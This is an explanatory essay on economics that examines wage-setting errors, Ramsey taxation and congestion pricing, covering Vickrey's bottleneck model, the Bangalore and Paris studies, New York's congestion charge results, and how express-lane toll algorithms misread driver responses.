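A 5% error costs the employer 2.5% of its profit when the elasticity is 4 but only 0.25% when it is 1, so the employer loses less from a mistake when its workers are less able to leave.

Far more Americans earn exactly $10.00 an hour than $9.90 or $10.10, and the preference for round numbers seems to come from employers rather than workers. In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, researchers varied the pay around 10 cents and $1.00 and found no jump in acceptance at either number. Payroll records from Minnesota, Oregon and Washington suggest that employers who paid $10.00 were up to 8% above or below their most profitable wage, which cost them between 1% and 5% of their profits. On Mechanical Turk,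 where the elasticity was only 0.1 to 0.2, missing the most profitable pay by as much as 18% would reduce profits by about 0.3%.

Ignorance doesn't explain all of this, because the estimates also cover employers who knowingly choose round numbers to keep payroll simple or to treat staff alike. The mistakes went in both directions about equally, so they helped some workers and hurt others.

Software might correct small pay errors that a busy manager would leave alone. Dube and colleagues found the most round-number pay in small firms and in construction, and a platform that sets pay for millions of jobs has more reason to pursue the last 1% of profit. But even careful trials have trouble detecting a difference of a quarter of a percent among a business's ordinary ups and downs. Large errors are easier to find and more tempting to fix, as with the deep pay cuts that Frydrych's model proposed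 for the Polish shift platform.

For public planners, too, the net gain changes little near the best toll. On the road with constant harm, tolls of $5 and $7 both produce a net gain of $28, 80 cents below the maximum. The 60 drivers who cannot move pay $300 in total under the $5 toll and $420 under the $7 toll, but a planner who looks only at the net gain has no reason to prefer the lower toll.

### Raising money from people who cannot leave

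Some public operators also need revenue, which gives them a reason to charge people who cannot respond. In 1927 Frank Ramsey asked how a government could raise a given sum through taxes on goods while doing the least damage. He concluded that the taxes should reduce purchases of every good by the same percentage. In the simplest case, each tax rate is inversely proportional to the good's elasticity of demand.

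Suppose commuters and leisure drivers each spend $1,000 on a road, with elasticities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the government wants about $500. A 25% tax on both groups causes a deadweight loss of about $31. Ramsey's rule would tax commuters at 40% and leisure drivers at 10%, which reduces both groups' driving by 8% and the loss to about $20. It saves $11 of waste by moving $150 of the bill from leisure drivers to commuters. (These figures ignore the small effect of reduced driving on revenue.)

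The pattern resembles what a profit-seeker would do, and Stiglitz notes that a monopolist selling several products would set prices much like Ramsey's. Almagro and colleagues show how a public operator can come to price like a monopolist. An operator with enough money charges for harm, but as its budget tightens it adds a growing share of the monopolist's markup, until in the extreme case it cares only about revenue. It also starts to judge the quality of its service by what marginal travelers want, since they might leave, and gives less weight to the time of the nurse, who will pay anyway.

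Stiglitz calls Ramsey's recommendations "distinctly unpleasant" because goods with low elasticities tend to be necessities, and taxing them heavily takes a larger share of a poor household's income. Ramsey avoided the problem by assuming that everyone was identical. Stiglitz notes that a government of identical people could charge everyone the same fixed sum and would not need to tax goods. Diamond and Mirrlees (1971), in *Optimal Taxation*, dropped the assumption and concluded that a government unable to redistribute by fixed payments would tax some goods and subsidize others to help poorer people, even if it needed no revenue. It would increase these taxes and subsidies until the gain in fairness no longer justified the added waste.

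Defenders of efficient pricing reply that the government can charge the efficient price and return the money through the income tax or a direct refund. Almagro and colleagues simulated this for Chicago. The best road tax, 38 cents per kilometer, produced a net gain of $3.67 million a week but cost travelers $34.27 million before any refund. Returning all the revenue reduced their loss to $0.26 million. Travelers gained overall only when the city spent some of the revenue on cheaper, more frequent transit and refunded the rest, and middle-income residents still lost. The simulation lets travelers change how they travel but not when, so it leaves out any benefit from shifting trips to other hours.

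Refunds work well for travelers as a group, but they are less good at reaching the individuals who had no choice. Two nurses on the same salary get the same income-based refund, even if one can start at nine and the other must start at seven. Stiglitz discusses a similar problem with heating. A household's fuel needs depend mainly on the local weather, which the government may be unable to observe for each home, but some households burn more because they like to be warm. He argues that a fuel subsidy for poor households could be justified because fuel use is a rough guide to need, although the subsidy would also encourage some people to turn up the heat.

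## Do city congestion charges work when many drivers cannot change their hours?

New York's congestion charge has reduced traffic and sped up roads, even though many American workers have no say over when they start work. This is hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rush hour, in which a charge works because people are willing to change when they travel. The charge works mostly because drivers can respond in other ways, and because a few drivers leaving a crowded road can speed up traffic considerably.

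### Vickrey's model of rush hour

Economists usually explain rush hour with a model that William Vickrey published in 1969. In the model, a commuter chooses when to arrive at work and bears costs for travel time, for arriving early and for arriving late. Suppose an hour of driving costs her $20, arriving an hour early costs $12, and arriving an hour late costs $47. Researchers typically assume ratios close to these.

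Everyone in the model must cross a bottleneck, such as a bridge, that lets through a fixed number of cars per minute. They all want to reach work at nine, but the bridge cannot carry them all at once, so a queue forms. Drivers adjust their departure times until nobody can do better by switching. Arriving at eight costs a driver the equivalent of $12 in inconvenience, so a driver who arrives at nine must wait 36 minutes longer in the queue, which also costs $12. If that wait were any shorter, more drivers would switch to arriving at nine and lengthen the queue.

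Time spent in the queue benefits no one, and a toll can replace the queue. Suppose the rush starts at eight. The city charges nothing at eight, raises the toll steadily to $12 at nine, and lowers it again for late arrivals. Drivers reach work at the same times as before, but nobody queues. They pay a toll equal to the value of the time they used to lose, and the city can spend the money on something useful.

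A person's schedule inflexibility is the extra travel time she would accept to avoid arriving an hour early. For this commuter, it is 36 minutes. *Improving the fit of structural models of congestion* (Hall, 2017) contrasts a shift worker with an academic. The shift worker gains little by trading an hour in the car for an hour chatting with co-workers before her shift, so her inflexibility is close to 60 minutes. The academic can start work whenever she arrives, so her inflexibility is close to zero.

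### Why shift workers leave no trace in travel times

If Vickrey's model is right, we should be able to infer how inflexible drivers are from how travel times change during rush hour. Hall compared the model with travel times in 2004 on State Route 91, a commuter highway near Los Angeles. Under the usual assumption about inflexibility, the model predicts that travel time before the peak rises by 36 minutes for each hour later a driver arrives. The actual rise was only 15 minutes, even in the steepest hour. When Hall fitted the model to the longest delays, it predicted a rush hour of only 46 minutes, and fitting it to the actual length of rush hour produced delays seven times too long. Roads in Chicago and Boston showed the same mismatch.

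The best-fitting values for inflexibility on State Route 91 are about 13 minutes for early arrival and 5 minutes for late arrival. Taken literally, these values mean that nobody on the road had even a moderately rigid schedule. Yet in the 2009 National Household Travel Survey, 58% of American workers said they could not choose when they started work. Even when Hall looked only at morning trips on interstate highways and counted every non-work trip as flexible, 29% of drivers were still very inflexible.

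The puzzle comes from assuming that everyone wants to arrive at the same moment. Most people would then have to arrive at some other time, and even the most rigid of them would need a shorter queue to make up for it. If people want to arrive at different times, the rigid ones can arrive exactly when they want to while others adjust.

Suppose a road carries academics, who would arrive an hour early to save more than 15 minutes of driving, and nurses, who would do so only to save close to 60. If travel times rose by more than 15 minutes per hour, some academics would travel earlier, which would thin out the peak until the rise was back to 15. The nurses would not change their hours to save 15 minutes, and they would make the same choice if the saving were 5 minutes or 50. The slope of the travel times therefore depends on the academics' flexibility and hardly at all on the nurses'. The nurses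 still take up road space and so lengthen rush hour, but an economist who infers preferences from the slope will conclude that every driver is as flexible as the academics.

Hall considered other explanations for the gap. People may be more flexible in the long run than in the short run, but many workers can never choose their start time. Drivers may also travel early because journeys are more predictable then. For that to explain the gap, unpredictability would have to account for about half of the total cost of travel time, but published estimates range from 15% to a third.

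This matters for policy because the missing nurses are inframarginal travelers, and including such travelers typically changed Hall's best toll by at least 25%. The bottleneck model suggests why including them also made the distribution of gains and losses look worse. Suppose the academics value their time at $40 an hour and the queue peaks at 30 minutes. The toll that replaces the queue must then peak at $20, because 30 minutes is worth $20 to the drivers who can choose when to travel. An academic who travels at the peak breaks even. A nurse whose time is worth $15 an hour pays $20 to save $7.50 worth of time. A surgeon with equally fixed hours, whose time is worth $100 an hour, gains $30.

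These losses depend on the design of the toll. In *Can Tolling Help Everyone*, Hall estimates that charging for only half the lanes of a highway could leave every group of road users better off and produce a net gain of $1,740 per road user per year. Someone with little money and a fixed start time can stay in the free lanes and continue to sit in traffic instead of paying the toll.

### An experiment in Bangalore

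Experiments with prices can come closer than travel times to showing how inflexible people are. In *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, Kreindler (2024) recruited 497 commuters in Bangalore, tracked their trips with a smartphone app, and deducted charges from a prepaid account. Some paid a charge that varied with their departure time around the peak. Others paid a flat fee for driving through a circular area on their usual route, which they could avoid by taking a longer route. Commuters' responses to the flat fee showed how much they valued travel time, and their responses to the departure-time charge showed how much they disliked changing their schedule.

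On ordinary days, the median commuter's departure time for work in this group had a standard deviation of 29 minutes, so it ranged over almost two hours. These commuters may not have minded when they traveled, or they may have had obligations that changed daily but fixed each day's start time. We cannot distinguish between these explanations from departure records alone.

When the departure charge applied, people left only three to four minutes earlier on average before the morning peak. The route charge had a much larger effect, raising use of the free detour by 27 percentage points. From these responses, Kreindler estimated that commuters disliked an hour of early arrival 90% as much as an hour of driving, which puts their schedule inflexibility at 54 minutes. The steepest part of the city's travel-time curve would have implied about 9 minutes for a typical trip. Hall's explanation predicts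 a gap in this direction, though the data cannot rule out even higher inflexibility.

Kreindler then simulated the best possible departure-time charges for the city, with the revenue returned to commuters in equal shares. In the simulation, the charges cut the average 37.5-minute trip by two and a half minutes, and the average commuter gained 8.9 rupees, or about 14 US cents. Excluding what the trip would cost on an empty road, peak congestion wastes 50% of commuters' costs in the classic bottleneck model, where commuters are fully flexible, compared with 5.7% in Bangalore.

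Inflexible schedules contributed less to these small gains than the way traffic affects delay on Bangalore's roads. Each extra car there adds about the same delay whether traffic is moderate or heavy, so moving a trip by a few minutes helps other people very little. When Kreindler made early arrival a quarter as burdensome in the simulation, the gains rose by 57%. When he made delay rise more steeply with traffic, they became almost five times as large. The experiment also charged people on days when they made no trip, to stop them from gaming it, so it could not measure how many would stop driving altogether.

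### Paris and Chicago in simulation

Kreindler looked mainly at when people drive. In *The Welfare Consequences of Urban Traffic Regulations*, Durrmeyer and Martínez (2024) of the Toulouse School of Economics also let people choose another way to travel. They modeled the morning trips to work or school of 15,470 people in the Paris region. Their travel surveys had no question about fixed hours, so they used a separate workforce survey to estimate the probability that people in each type of job could choose their departure time. They then estimated preferences and constraints together, using when people in different jobs traveled to infer who was stuck in the peak and who was stuck outside it.

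A toll operator lacks this kind of outside information, although it covers occupations rather than individuals, so it would not show that a particular nurse's ward is unusually flexible about hours.

Moderate tolls produced a net gain for society in the Paris simulation, but only because of the revenue. Before the city returned any of it, travelers lost more by paying or giving up the car than they gained from faster roads, and few people were better off. Middle-income residents lost the most. A flat toll was especially hard on travelers because it mainly discouraged short trips, so it had to be high to reduce traffic much. A charge per kilometer was more efficient because it fell on the long trips that cause the most congestion.

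Durrmeyer and Martínez also simulated a planner who could set a different toll for each person. To maximize total welfare, including revenue, the planner charged high tolls to the people most likely to pay them anyway, since their payments were only a transfer. To maximize travelers' gains instead, the planner kept some people off the road with high tolls and let others drive free.

Travelers do only slightly better in the Chicago study by Almagro and colleagues, revised in July 2026, where they lose even after a full refund. Part of the reason may be that an hour is worth an estimated $8 to the lowest-income fifth of travelers and $57 to the highest, so the value of saving the same number of minutes varies widely. The roads also matter, since the study estimates that a 10% fall in traffic shortens journeys by only 1% to 2%. Combining road pricing with better transit raised the net gain from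 $3.67 million to $6.56 million a week, which suggests that giving people an alternative to driving is worth about as much as charging them to drive.

### New York's forecasts and results

New York provides the strongest evidence that congestion charges can work. Since January 5, 2025, most cars have paid $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, and a quarter of that overnight. Before the launch, 90% of economists in a survey expected congestion inside the zone to fall substantially, but most were unsure whether traffic would get worse just outside it. Opponents predicted that drivers would move to roads in the outer boroughs.

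The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit and collects the toll, reports that entries from January to October 2025 were 11% lower than they would have been without the toll. The monthly reduction ranged from 8% to 14%, according to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). The MTA based its estimate of entries without the toll on October counts from 2022 and 2023, adjusted for the season, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how traffic would have changed since then. Later counts from the same cameras can be compared from year to year without such an estimate. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of the public records, found that weekday entries between March and mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and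 ride-hail vehicles rose by 2%.

Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, estimate that New York's toll also raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. They used Google Maps data to compare the city with a weighted combination of other American cities that had no such toll. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterward. They think it may have shrunk because some drivers returned once they learned that the roads were faster.

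Simple before-and-after comparisons show smaller gains. The MTA found that weekday speeds in the zone rose by 4% in 2025. A presentation by the Citizens Budget Commission, a local research group, in the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026) found that taxi and ride-hail trips within the zone were only 1% faster than in 2024. The city's indicator for yellow taxis has even fallen to a record low of 6.5 miles an hour, according to SparkyData. These measures cover different vehicles and hours, and none of them estimates what speeds would have been without the toll. The 11% figure does, so it is the best guide to the toll's effect, though it doesn't mean that traffic is 11% faster than it was before the toll.

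The feared side effects mostly did not appear. Planners and opponents had expected trucks to avoid Manhattan by using roads such as the Cross Bronx Expressway, which would have worsened air pollution there. Total traffic on that road fell by 7.4% and truck traffic by 4.3%, according to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026). The city's health department found no increase in pollution near the major highways outside the zone, according to Warren's *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (2026). Net revenue in the first year exceeded $550 million, against a projection of $500 million. Higher revenue could mean that fewer drivers responded to the charge than planners expected, so traffic speeds are better evidence of success.

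### Why fixed hours mattered less in New York

Unlike Vickrey's charge, New York's is the same from 5:00 to 21:00, so a commuter who moves her trip from 8:00 to 10:00 saves nothing. She would save $6.75 only by travelling before 5:00 or after 21:00.

Some drivers in New York did change their hours. The MTA found that weekday entries rose above their earlier level only in the hour before 5:00 and fell most in the next two hours. The Citizens Budget Commission's charts show persistent spikes just before 5:00 and at 21:00. The shift appears among passenger cars but not among trucks or taxis. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, used data on visits to businesses and detected a 5.75% shift at 5:00 on weekdays, but none at the other times when the price changes. The evidence for an evening shift is therefore weaker than the spike at 21:00 suggests.

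A small shift at dawn cannot explain why entries fell at nearly every other hour, so many people must have stopped driving in or started doing so less often. Some of them probably took the subway, which carried about 40,600 more people into the zone each morning peak in 2025 than the year before, a rise of 7%. Ridership was already growing before the toll, so only part of that increase is likely to come from former drivers. Someone who starts work at seven can switch to the subway without changing their hours, if a train arrives in time. New York has by far the best rapid transit in the United States, and a city without such trains would have to rely much more on people changing their hours.

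### How a few departures help everyone

Suppose a bridge can carry 60 cars a minute, and 66 a minute arrive between seven and eight. By eight o'clock, 360 cars are waiting and the last of them faces a six-minute delay. If 5% of drivers stay at home or take the train, an average of 62.7 cars a minute arrive, the queue at eight falls to 162 cars, and the longest delay falls by more than half, to 2.7 minutes. If only 50 cars a minute had been arriving before the cut, there would have been no queue, and the same 5% cut would have saved nobody any time.

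When other drivers respond to the toll, a driver who cannot change her hours saves as much time as anyone else who crosses at eight. But she also pays the toll, and the 3.3 minutes she saves make up for a $4 increase only if she values her time at about $73 an hour or more.

Cook and colleagues found this pattern on the roads into Manhattan. In the first version of their study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), they estimated how speed depends on the density of cars on each road. Density fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel in the first two months of the charge, but speeds rose by over 5 miles an hour more on the bridge, because traffic there had been at a density where a few cars made a large difference to speed.

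The benefits spread well beyond the toll zone, since people driving to Manhattan share roads with people who are going elsewhere. On roads outside the zone where at least 80% of drivers were traveling to or from it, average speeds rose by 6.4%. Where fewer than 20% were, highways and main roads still became 1% to 1.5% faster. Each driver on those roads saves a few seconds, but there are a great many of them. The researchers' draft slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, give daily totals for private cars, valuing everyone's time at $40 an hour:

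| | Trips into the toll zone | All other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 |
| Average time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Tolls paid | About $2.2 million | None |
| Net effect on drivers | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million |

In New York, drivers as a whole gained about $1.9 million a day before the MTA spent any of the toll money. The simulations of Paris and Chicago found that travelers lose before refunds. One likely reason for the difference is that New York charges for only about 1% of the region's car trips, so nearly everyone who benefits from faster roads pays no toll, while Chicago's simulated tax applied to every kilometer driven. Another is that New York's roads seem to have been closer to the point at which a few cars affect traffic speed.

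The toll helped some people who could not choose when to travel. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, a study of about 1.6 million emergency medical incidents, finds that the toll shortened ambulance travel times near the zone's boundary by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%.

### The drivers who kept paying

Drivers as a whole gain, but the typical person who pays the toll does not. The slides imply that a driver entering the zone comes out ahead only if her time is worth at least $169 an hour. A January 2026 revision of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* lowered that to $153. Both figures leave out the journey home, which is also faster and toll-free. If it saves her as much time as the journey in, the threshold falls to about $77 an hour, still far more than most nurses earn. She may also benefit from the $15 billion of transit projects that the toll supports,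 but if she drives because no train fits her shift, better train service helps her only if it includes a train she can use.

Refunds or transit spending could compensate many of these people. Ren, Ji and Chow (2025), in *Distributional welfare impacts and compensatory transit strategies under NYC congestion pricing*, estimate that making every population group and county better off would require cutting transit waits by one to two minutes and providing a subsidy of $100 million to $300 million a year. The subsidy is less than the toll raises, but New York State has already committed the revenue to the MTA's transit projects. The estimate also relies on group averages, so a county can count as better off even if its night-shift workers are worse off.

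Nobody has published figures on how many of the remaining drivers have fixed hours or lack a workable train. The toll cameras count a car once for each day it enters, regardless of who drives it, and as with the nurse's toll record, the payments do not show why people made them. The Google Maps data are anonymous. They show that speeds rose by similar amounts in richer and poorer neighborhoods, but this measures the time people saved and not the burden of the $9 toll, which is a much larger share of a cleaner's pay than of a lawyer's.

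It is just as hard to tell why some people stopped driving. The 7% fall in car entries between 2025 and 2026 may include commuters who found they preferred the subway and a few who gave up a job in Manhattan. Entries fell most between 5:00 and 7:00, when many of the drivers were probably early-shift workers. Some evidently crossed before 5:00 instead, which for someone whose shift starts at 7:00 means two unpaid hours to save $6.75.

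Newer research has begun to focus on these differences between drivers. *Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an October 2026 working paper by Ater, Ross, Shany and Vasserman that combines an experiment on nearly 10,000 Israeli drivers with a model of the road network. They conclude that the case for a charge depends on who can change their travel plans and where the money goes, as well as on whether traffic gets lighter. New York will provide a further test in 2028, when its toll rises to $12. Cameras will record how many more drivers stop entering the toll zone, but a survey would be needed to learn why the rest still drive in.

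## What does a toll algorithm learn from drivers who pay at almost any price?

New York's toll changes only at fixed hours. The price changes every few minutes on many express lanes, which are toll lanes that run beside free lanes on the same highway. Drivers decide whether to pay it when they are already on the road. Buses and carpools usually travel free, and solo drivers pay the posted price. *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?* (Cook and Li, 2024) cites a count of 53 American highways with express lanes at the end of 2019, 40 of which varied the toll with traffic.

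### One adjustment cycle

Janson and Levinson's *HOT or Not* describes a toll rule simple enough to work through by hand, which Minnesota used in 2011 and 2012 on two highways into Minneapolis. Sensors in the road counted cars every 30 seconds, and software converted the counts into density, the number of cars per mile of lane, averaged over six minutes. The software reset the toll every three minutes. Above 19 cars per mile, each additional car per mile added 25 cents. Each range of densities also had a minimum and a maximum toll.

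Suppose the toll is $2.50 and density rises from 30 cars a mile to 35. The five extra cars a mile would add $1.25, bringing the toll to $3.75, but the rule caps it at $3.50 for densities between 32 and 42. If that price keeps enough solo drivers out, density falls and the toll comes down. If the lane keeps filling, the toll keeps rising until it reaches the $8 maximum.

The calculation doesn't use an estimate of elasticity or any information about who paid or why. Its only assumption about people is that a higher toll keeps some of them out. Los Angeles and Washington State apply the same idea every five minutes. In Los Angeles, if the toll doesn't keep the average speed above 45 miles an hour, the lane closes to solo drivers. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 468-270-077*, the rule for Interstate 405 near Seattle, requires speeds above 45 for at least 90% of peak time and allows tolls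 from $1 to $15.

These rules react to cars that have already entered the lane, so the toll can rise too late to prevent a jam. *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows* (2024) reviews algorithms that forecast traffic to raise the toll sooner. A forecast requires an estimate of how drivers respond to the toll, and the toll lane's own records are the obvious source.

### Why more drivers seemed to enter when the toll rose

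In Minnesota, Janson and Levinson compared each change in the toll with the change in density over the next three minutes. Density usually rose after the toll did, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The statistically significant elasticities ranged from about +0.3 to +0.8.

They also analyzed three experiments in which the state changed the toll rule without telling drivers. The third and clearest lasted five weeks in December 2012 and January 2013. The state lowered the densities at which higher tolls applied, so drivers paid more for the same traffic. The average toll rose by 41% and density by 14% compared with a year earlier, after subtracting the year-on-year change in the weeks before the experiment. The first two experiments are hard to interpret because tolls in their comparison periods had risen almost as much or far more.

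Janson and Levinson think that drivers took a high toll to mean congestion ahead. The signs showed no travel times, so the price was the best clue available. Carpools, which paid nothing, also used the lane more than in the comparison period, perhaps because their drivers interpreted the toll the same way. Speeds in the free lanes hardly differed between the two periods, which is evidence against heavier traffic as the explanation.

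Other details weaken the result. The number of vehicles passing per hour rose by only 4.5%, so most of the increase in density seems to have come from slower traffic rather than extra cars. The new rule was also supposed to raise the average toll by only about 15%. Much of the increase beyond that probably came from the denser traffic, since the software still set the toll from density during the experiment.

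A hypothetical lane shows how misleading this can be. Its toll rises by 25 cents for each extra car per mile, and each $1 increase in the toll actually keeps two cars per mile out. Rush hour is building, and if the toll stayed constant, density would rise by six cars per mile every three minutes.

| Time | Density if the toll had stayed at $1 | Toll | Actual density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 20 | $1 | 20 |
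| 7:03 | 26 | $2 | 24 |
| 7:06 | 32 | $3 | 28 |
| 7:09 | 38 | $4 | 32 |

An analyst who has only the last two columns will find that each extra dollar of toll goes with four more cars per mile, when the true effect is two fewer. The analyst would get four however drivers responded, because the figure is the inverse of the software's own setting, 25 cents per car. If nobody responded to the toll at all, for example, density would rise by six cars per mile each cycle and the toll by $1.50, which is again four cars per mile for each dollar.

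A system trained on this record would predict that higher tolls attract drivers. If it were set to reduce the number of cars in the lane, it would cut the toll as the lane filled.

### Separating the drivers from the rule

The toll affects traffic while traffic affects the toll, a problem economists call simultaneity. *Behavioral Responses to Congestion Pricing* (Gross, 2018) addressed it using about 1.07 million five-minute records from State Route 167, south of Seattle. A simple comparison gave an elasticity of +1.00, and adjusting for the time savings and reliability the lane offered reduced it to +0.35.

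Gross then made two corrections. The first was to compare changes in tolls and traffic from one five-minute period to the next instead of their levels, since both are high all through rush hour. The second used the fact that when the algorithm calculates a higher toll for an entrance farther down the road, drivers at earlier entrances pay that toll too. Some of the variation in what they pay is therefore unrelated to how many cars are entering where they are. With both corrections, the elasticity was −0.16, so a 10% higher toll would keep out about 1.6% of paying drivers.

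One weakness of the method is that traffic farther down the road may also make drivers more willing to pay. Gross adjusts for the time they could expect to save, but that adjustment relies on a statistical guess at what they expected.

Cook and Li found a cleaner test on Interstate 405, where the algorithm calculates a price and rounds it to the nearest 25 cents, so nearly identical traffic conditions can produce tolls 25 cents apart. When the price rounded up instead of down, the number of paying drivers fell by 6% to 9%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Away from the rounding thresholds, use rose with the toll, as in Minnesota. The drop also appeared at entrances where signs displayed travel times, which gave drivers less need to guess them from the price.

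This is good evidence that a higher toll deters drivers when the time saved stays the same, but it doesn't prove that Minnesotans ignored the price as a sign of congestion. On a road without travel-time signs, a higher toll could deter some drivers and lead others to think the free lanes are jammed, and an operator would need to know which effect was larger. In the invented lane, if each dollar added to the toll attracted four or more extra cars per mile, every increase would trigger a bigger one until the toll hit its ceiling.

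The wrong sign also makes any estimate of how much drivers value their time unreliable. Economists calculate the value of an hour by comparing how people respond to time with how they respond to money. In Gross's uncorrected model with the time and reliability adjustments, an hour saved was worth minus $50, which would mean that drivers pay to lose time. After the corrections, it was worth $6.70.

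### Paying not to be late

Even after these corrections, most drivers in the lane stay when the toll rises a little. On average, the drivers Janson and Levinson studied saved less than three minutes and paid the equivalent of $60 to $124 per hour saved.

Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020), in *The Value of Urgency*, looked for the reason on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles, where a 10.5-mile express lane runs toward downtown. They had records of 433,623 weekday morning trips by private account holders in 2013. For each trip, they compared the time in the express lane with the time the same stretch would have taken in the free lanes. Because accounts appeared repeatedly, they could estimate preferences separately for each driver who used the lane at least five times.

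Their model divides the toll into three parts:

toll paid = urgency + (value of time × time saved) + (value of reliability × improvement in reliability)

Urgency is the same amount whether the lane saves two minutes or ten, because it represents the penalty for being late at all, such as a written warning for missing the start of a shift. Reliability is how much less travel time varies in the express lane.

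Drivers paid an average toll of $3.73 to save 4.3 minutes. Bento and colleagues attribute $3.24 of that toll, or 87%, to urgency. They estimate the value of time at $8.19 an hour, which is ordinary for a city where the average wage was about $20.

A model that values every minute equally would divide $3.73 by 4.3 minutes and estimate that these drivers value their time at $52 an hour. By that estimate, they would pay $1.73 to save two minutes and $8.67 to save ten. But if urgency accounts for $3.24 and only the remaining 49 cents grows with the time saved, they would pay about $3.47 to save two minutes and $4.38 to save ten. The per-minute model therefore underestimates what drivers will pay for small time savings and overestimates what they will pay for large ones, so on some mornings it wrongly predicts whether they will pay the toll.

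The algorithm also treats people in a hurry as if they were rich. For the tenth of trips that saved the least time, the tolls would imply a wage of $640 an hour, or $1.3 million a year, but the most common cars in the lane were Honda Civics, Toyota Corollas and Toyota Camrys. The drivers who seemed to value time most used the lane only about nine times a month, while someone who really valued time that highly would use it nearly every day.

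The timing of trips fits the lateness explanation. Use of the lane rose in the 10 to 15 minutes before 7:00, 8:00 and 8:30 and fell right after each of those times. Each account's morning trips also ended at about the same time each day, while the end times of afternoon trips varied much more.

But the urgency figure is the part of the toll that does not grow with time saved or reliability, so it could include the comfort of a moving lane or a belief that the lane saves more time than it does. Bento and colleagues tested the second possibility when the operator put up signs showing the time saved, and their estimate of urgency rose instead of falling. Experienced drivers also behaved much like new ones. The exact 87% is less certain because a density rule, rather than drivers' bids, set the toll they were trying to explain. That doesn't undermine the main finding that thousands of people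 with ordinary cars paid several dollars to save a minute or two.

Toll records do not distinguish a nurse who has already had one warning for lateness from a lawyer who hates walking into meetings late. The same nurse may stay in the free lanes on a morning when she left home on time. Drivers often pay almost any price because of that morning's circumstances, so a system that labels the nurse a high-value customer will be wrong about her on most other days.

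### The express lane as insurance

Someone who can never be late may benefit from an express lane she rarely uses. Suppose the free lanes take 30 minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 50 minutes on the tenth. Without an express lane, a nurse who can't be late has to leave 50 minutes before her shift every day. With an express lane that always takes 30 minutes and costs $10 when the free lanes jam, she can leave 20 minutes later every day and pay the toll only on the bad morning, for an average of $1 a day. Those 20 minutes might mean she doesn't need a sitter before dawn.

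Cook and Li call this the option value of the lane, and Stanford IRiSS's *Pearl Li*, a profile of one of the researchers, calls it "insurance value." Cook and Li estimated it using every toll transaction on Interstate 405 in 2019. In their model, drivers choose when to leave without knowing the day's traffic, then see the toll and travel times and choose a lane. They compared the southbound morning rush with a simulated one in which all the lanes were free.

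| Income of driver's neighborhood | Average toll paid per day | Average time saved | Drivers' total gain per day before refunds | Total gain per day after equal refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $1.30 | 2.3 minutes | −$4,000 | +$5,000 |
| Second quarter | $0.76 | 1.4 minutes | −$7,400 | +$1,900 |
| Third quarter | $0.59 | 1.0 minute | −$8,800 | +$600 |
| Highest quarter | $0.46 | 0.8 minutes | −$8,900 | +$1,000 |

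The net gain was about $8,500 a day, and option value made up 81% of it. People from the poorest neighborhoods gained most because they tended to live farther out. The toll rises more slowly with distance than the time saved does, so drivers pay less per minute saved on longer trips. The typical price of a saved minute was 48 cents on the full 17-mile route and $14.65 on one of the shortest between seven and eight in the morning.

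The gains depend on the refunds, which are hypothetical. According to the Washington State Transportation Commission's *2025 I-405-SR 167 Toll Rate Setting*, the state may spend toll revenue only on running the lanes, repaying the debt on them and improving the same highway corridor. Better roads may partly compensate drivers, but in the model every income group loses unless it gets the money back.

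Discounts for low-income drivers did not help much. In the simulation, halving their tolls drew so many of them into the lane that it slowed, and even the lowest-income quarter was about $1,100 a day worse off than under the existing tolls. A flat $2 discount left that group $400 better off but cost drivers and the state $6,400 a day overall.

The model also describes people with rigid schedules poorly, although the insurance argument fits them best. It sets the cost of lateness at $4.33 an hour for everyone, with no fixed penalty for missing a deadline, so a nurse who arrives five minutes into her shift loses 36 cents. An hour of driving costs the average person $20.40 and arriving an hour early costs $3.53, so that person would drive about 10 extra minutes to avoid arriving an hour early. This measure of schedule inflexibility is close to the figure that Hall found misleading on State Route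 91 and far below the 54 minutes that Kreindler measured in Bangalore.

Cook and Li inferred these costs largely from rainy mornings, when travel times are harder to predict. Drivers who dread being late should leave earlier when it rains, but few did. However, a parent whose sitter arrives at six cannot leave at 5:45, no matter how much she fears being late, and other drivers may already leave enough time for bad weather. In the model, both look like people who don't much mind when they arrive.

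If being late harms these drivers more than the model assumes, the lane is probably worth more to those who can afford $10 on a bad morning. The others can't use it to protect themselves from being late.

### Free lanes and the purpose of the toll

An express lane toll does less harm to people without choices than the toll in the nurse's example, mainly because a free road remains. *High-Occupancy Toll Lanes* (2020), a discussion paper for the OECD's International Transport Forum, argues that who gains from a toll depends on whether travelers have an alternative to paying. A driver who stays in the free lanes loses only if those lanes become slower. In Los Angeles, where the express lane replaced a carpool lane, Bento and colleagues found no measurable change in free-lane speeds. In Cook and Li's comparison for Interstate 405, tolling leaves fewer lanes for drivers who don't pay, and people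 making short trips are worse off.

The free lane also makes a payment more informative, because a driver who pays $8 could have driven for free. But that was hardly a real option if she would have lost her job by taking the slower trip.

The purpose of the toll matters as much. Suppose an express lane can carry 1,000 cars an hour. Each hour, 400 urgent drivers would pay up to $15 to use it, and another 1,000 flexible drivers would pay at most amounts spread evenly between $0 and $5. An algorithm designed to keep the lane full but moving settles on a $2 toll, at which 600 of the flexible drivers join the 400 urgent ones. This process doesn't reveal that the urgent drivers would have paid $15, and the algorithm doesn't need that information to manage traffic.

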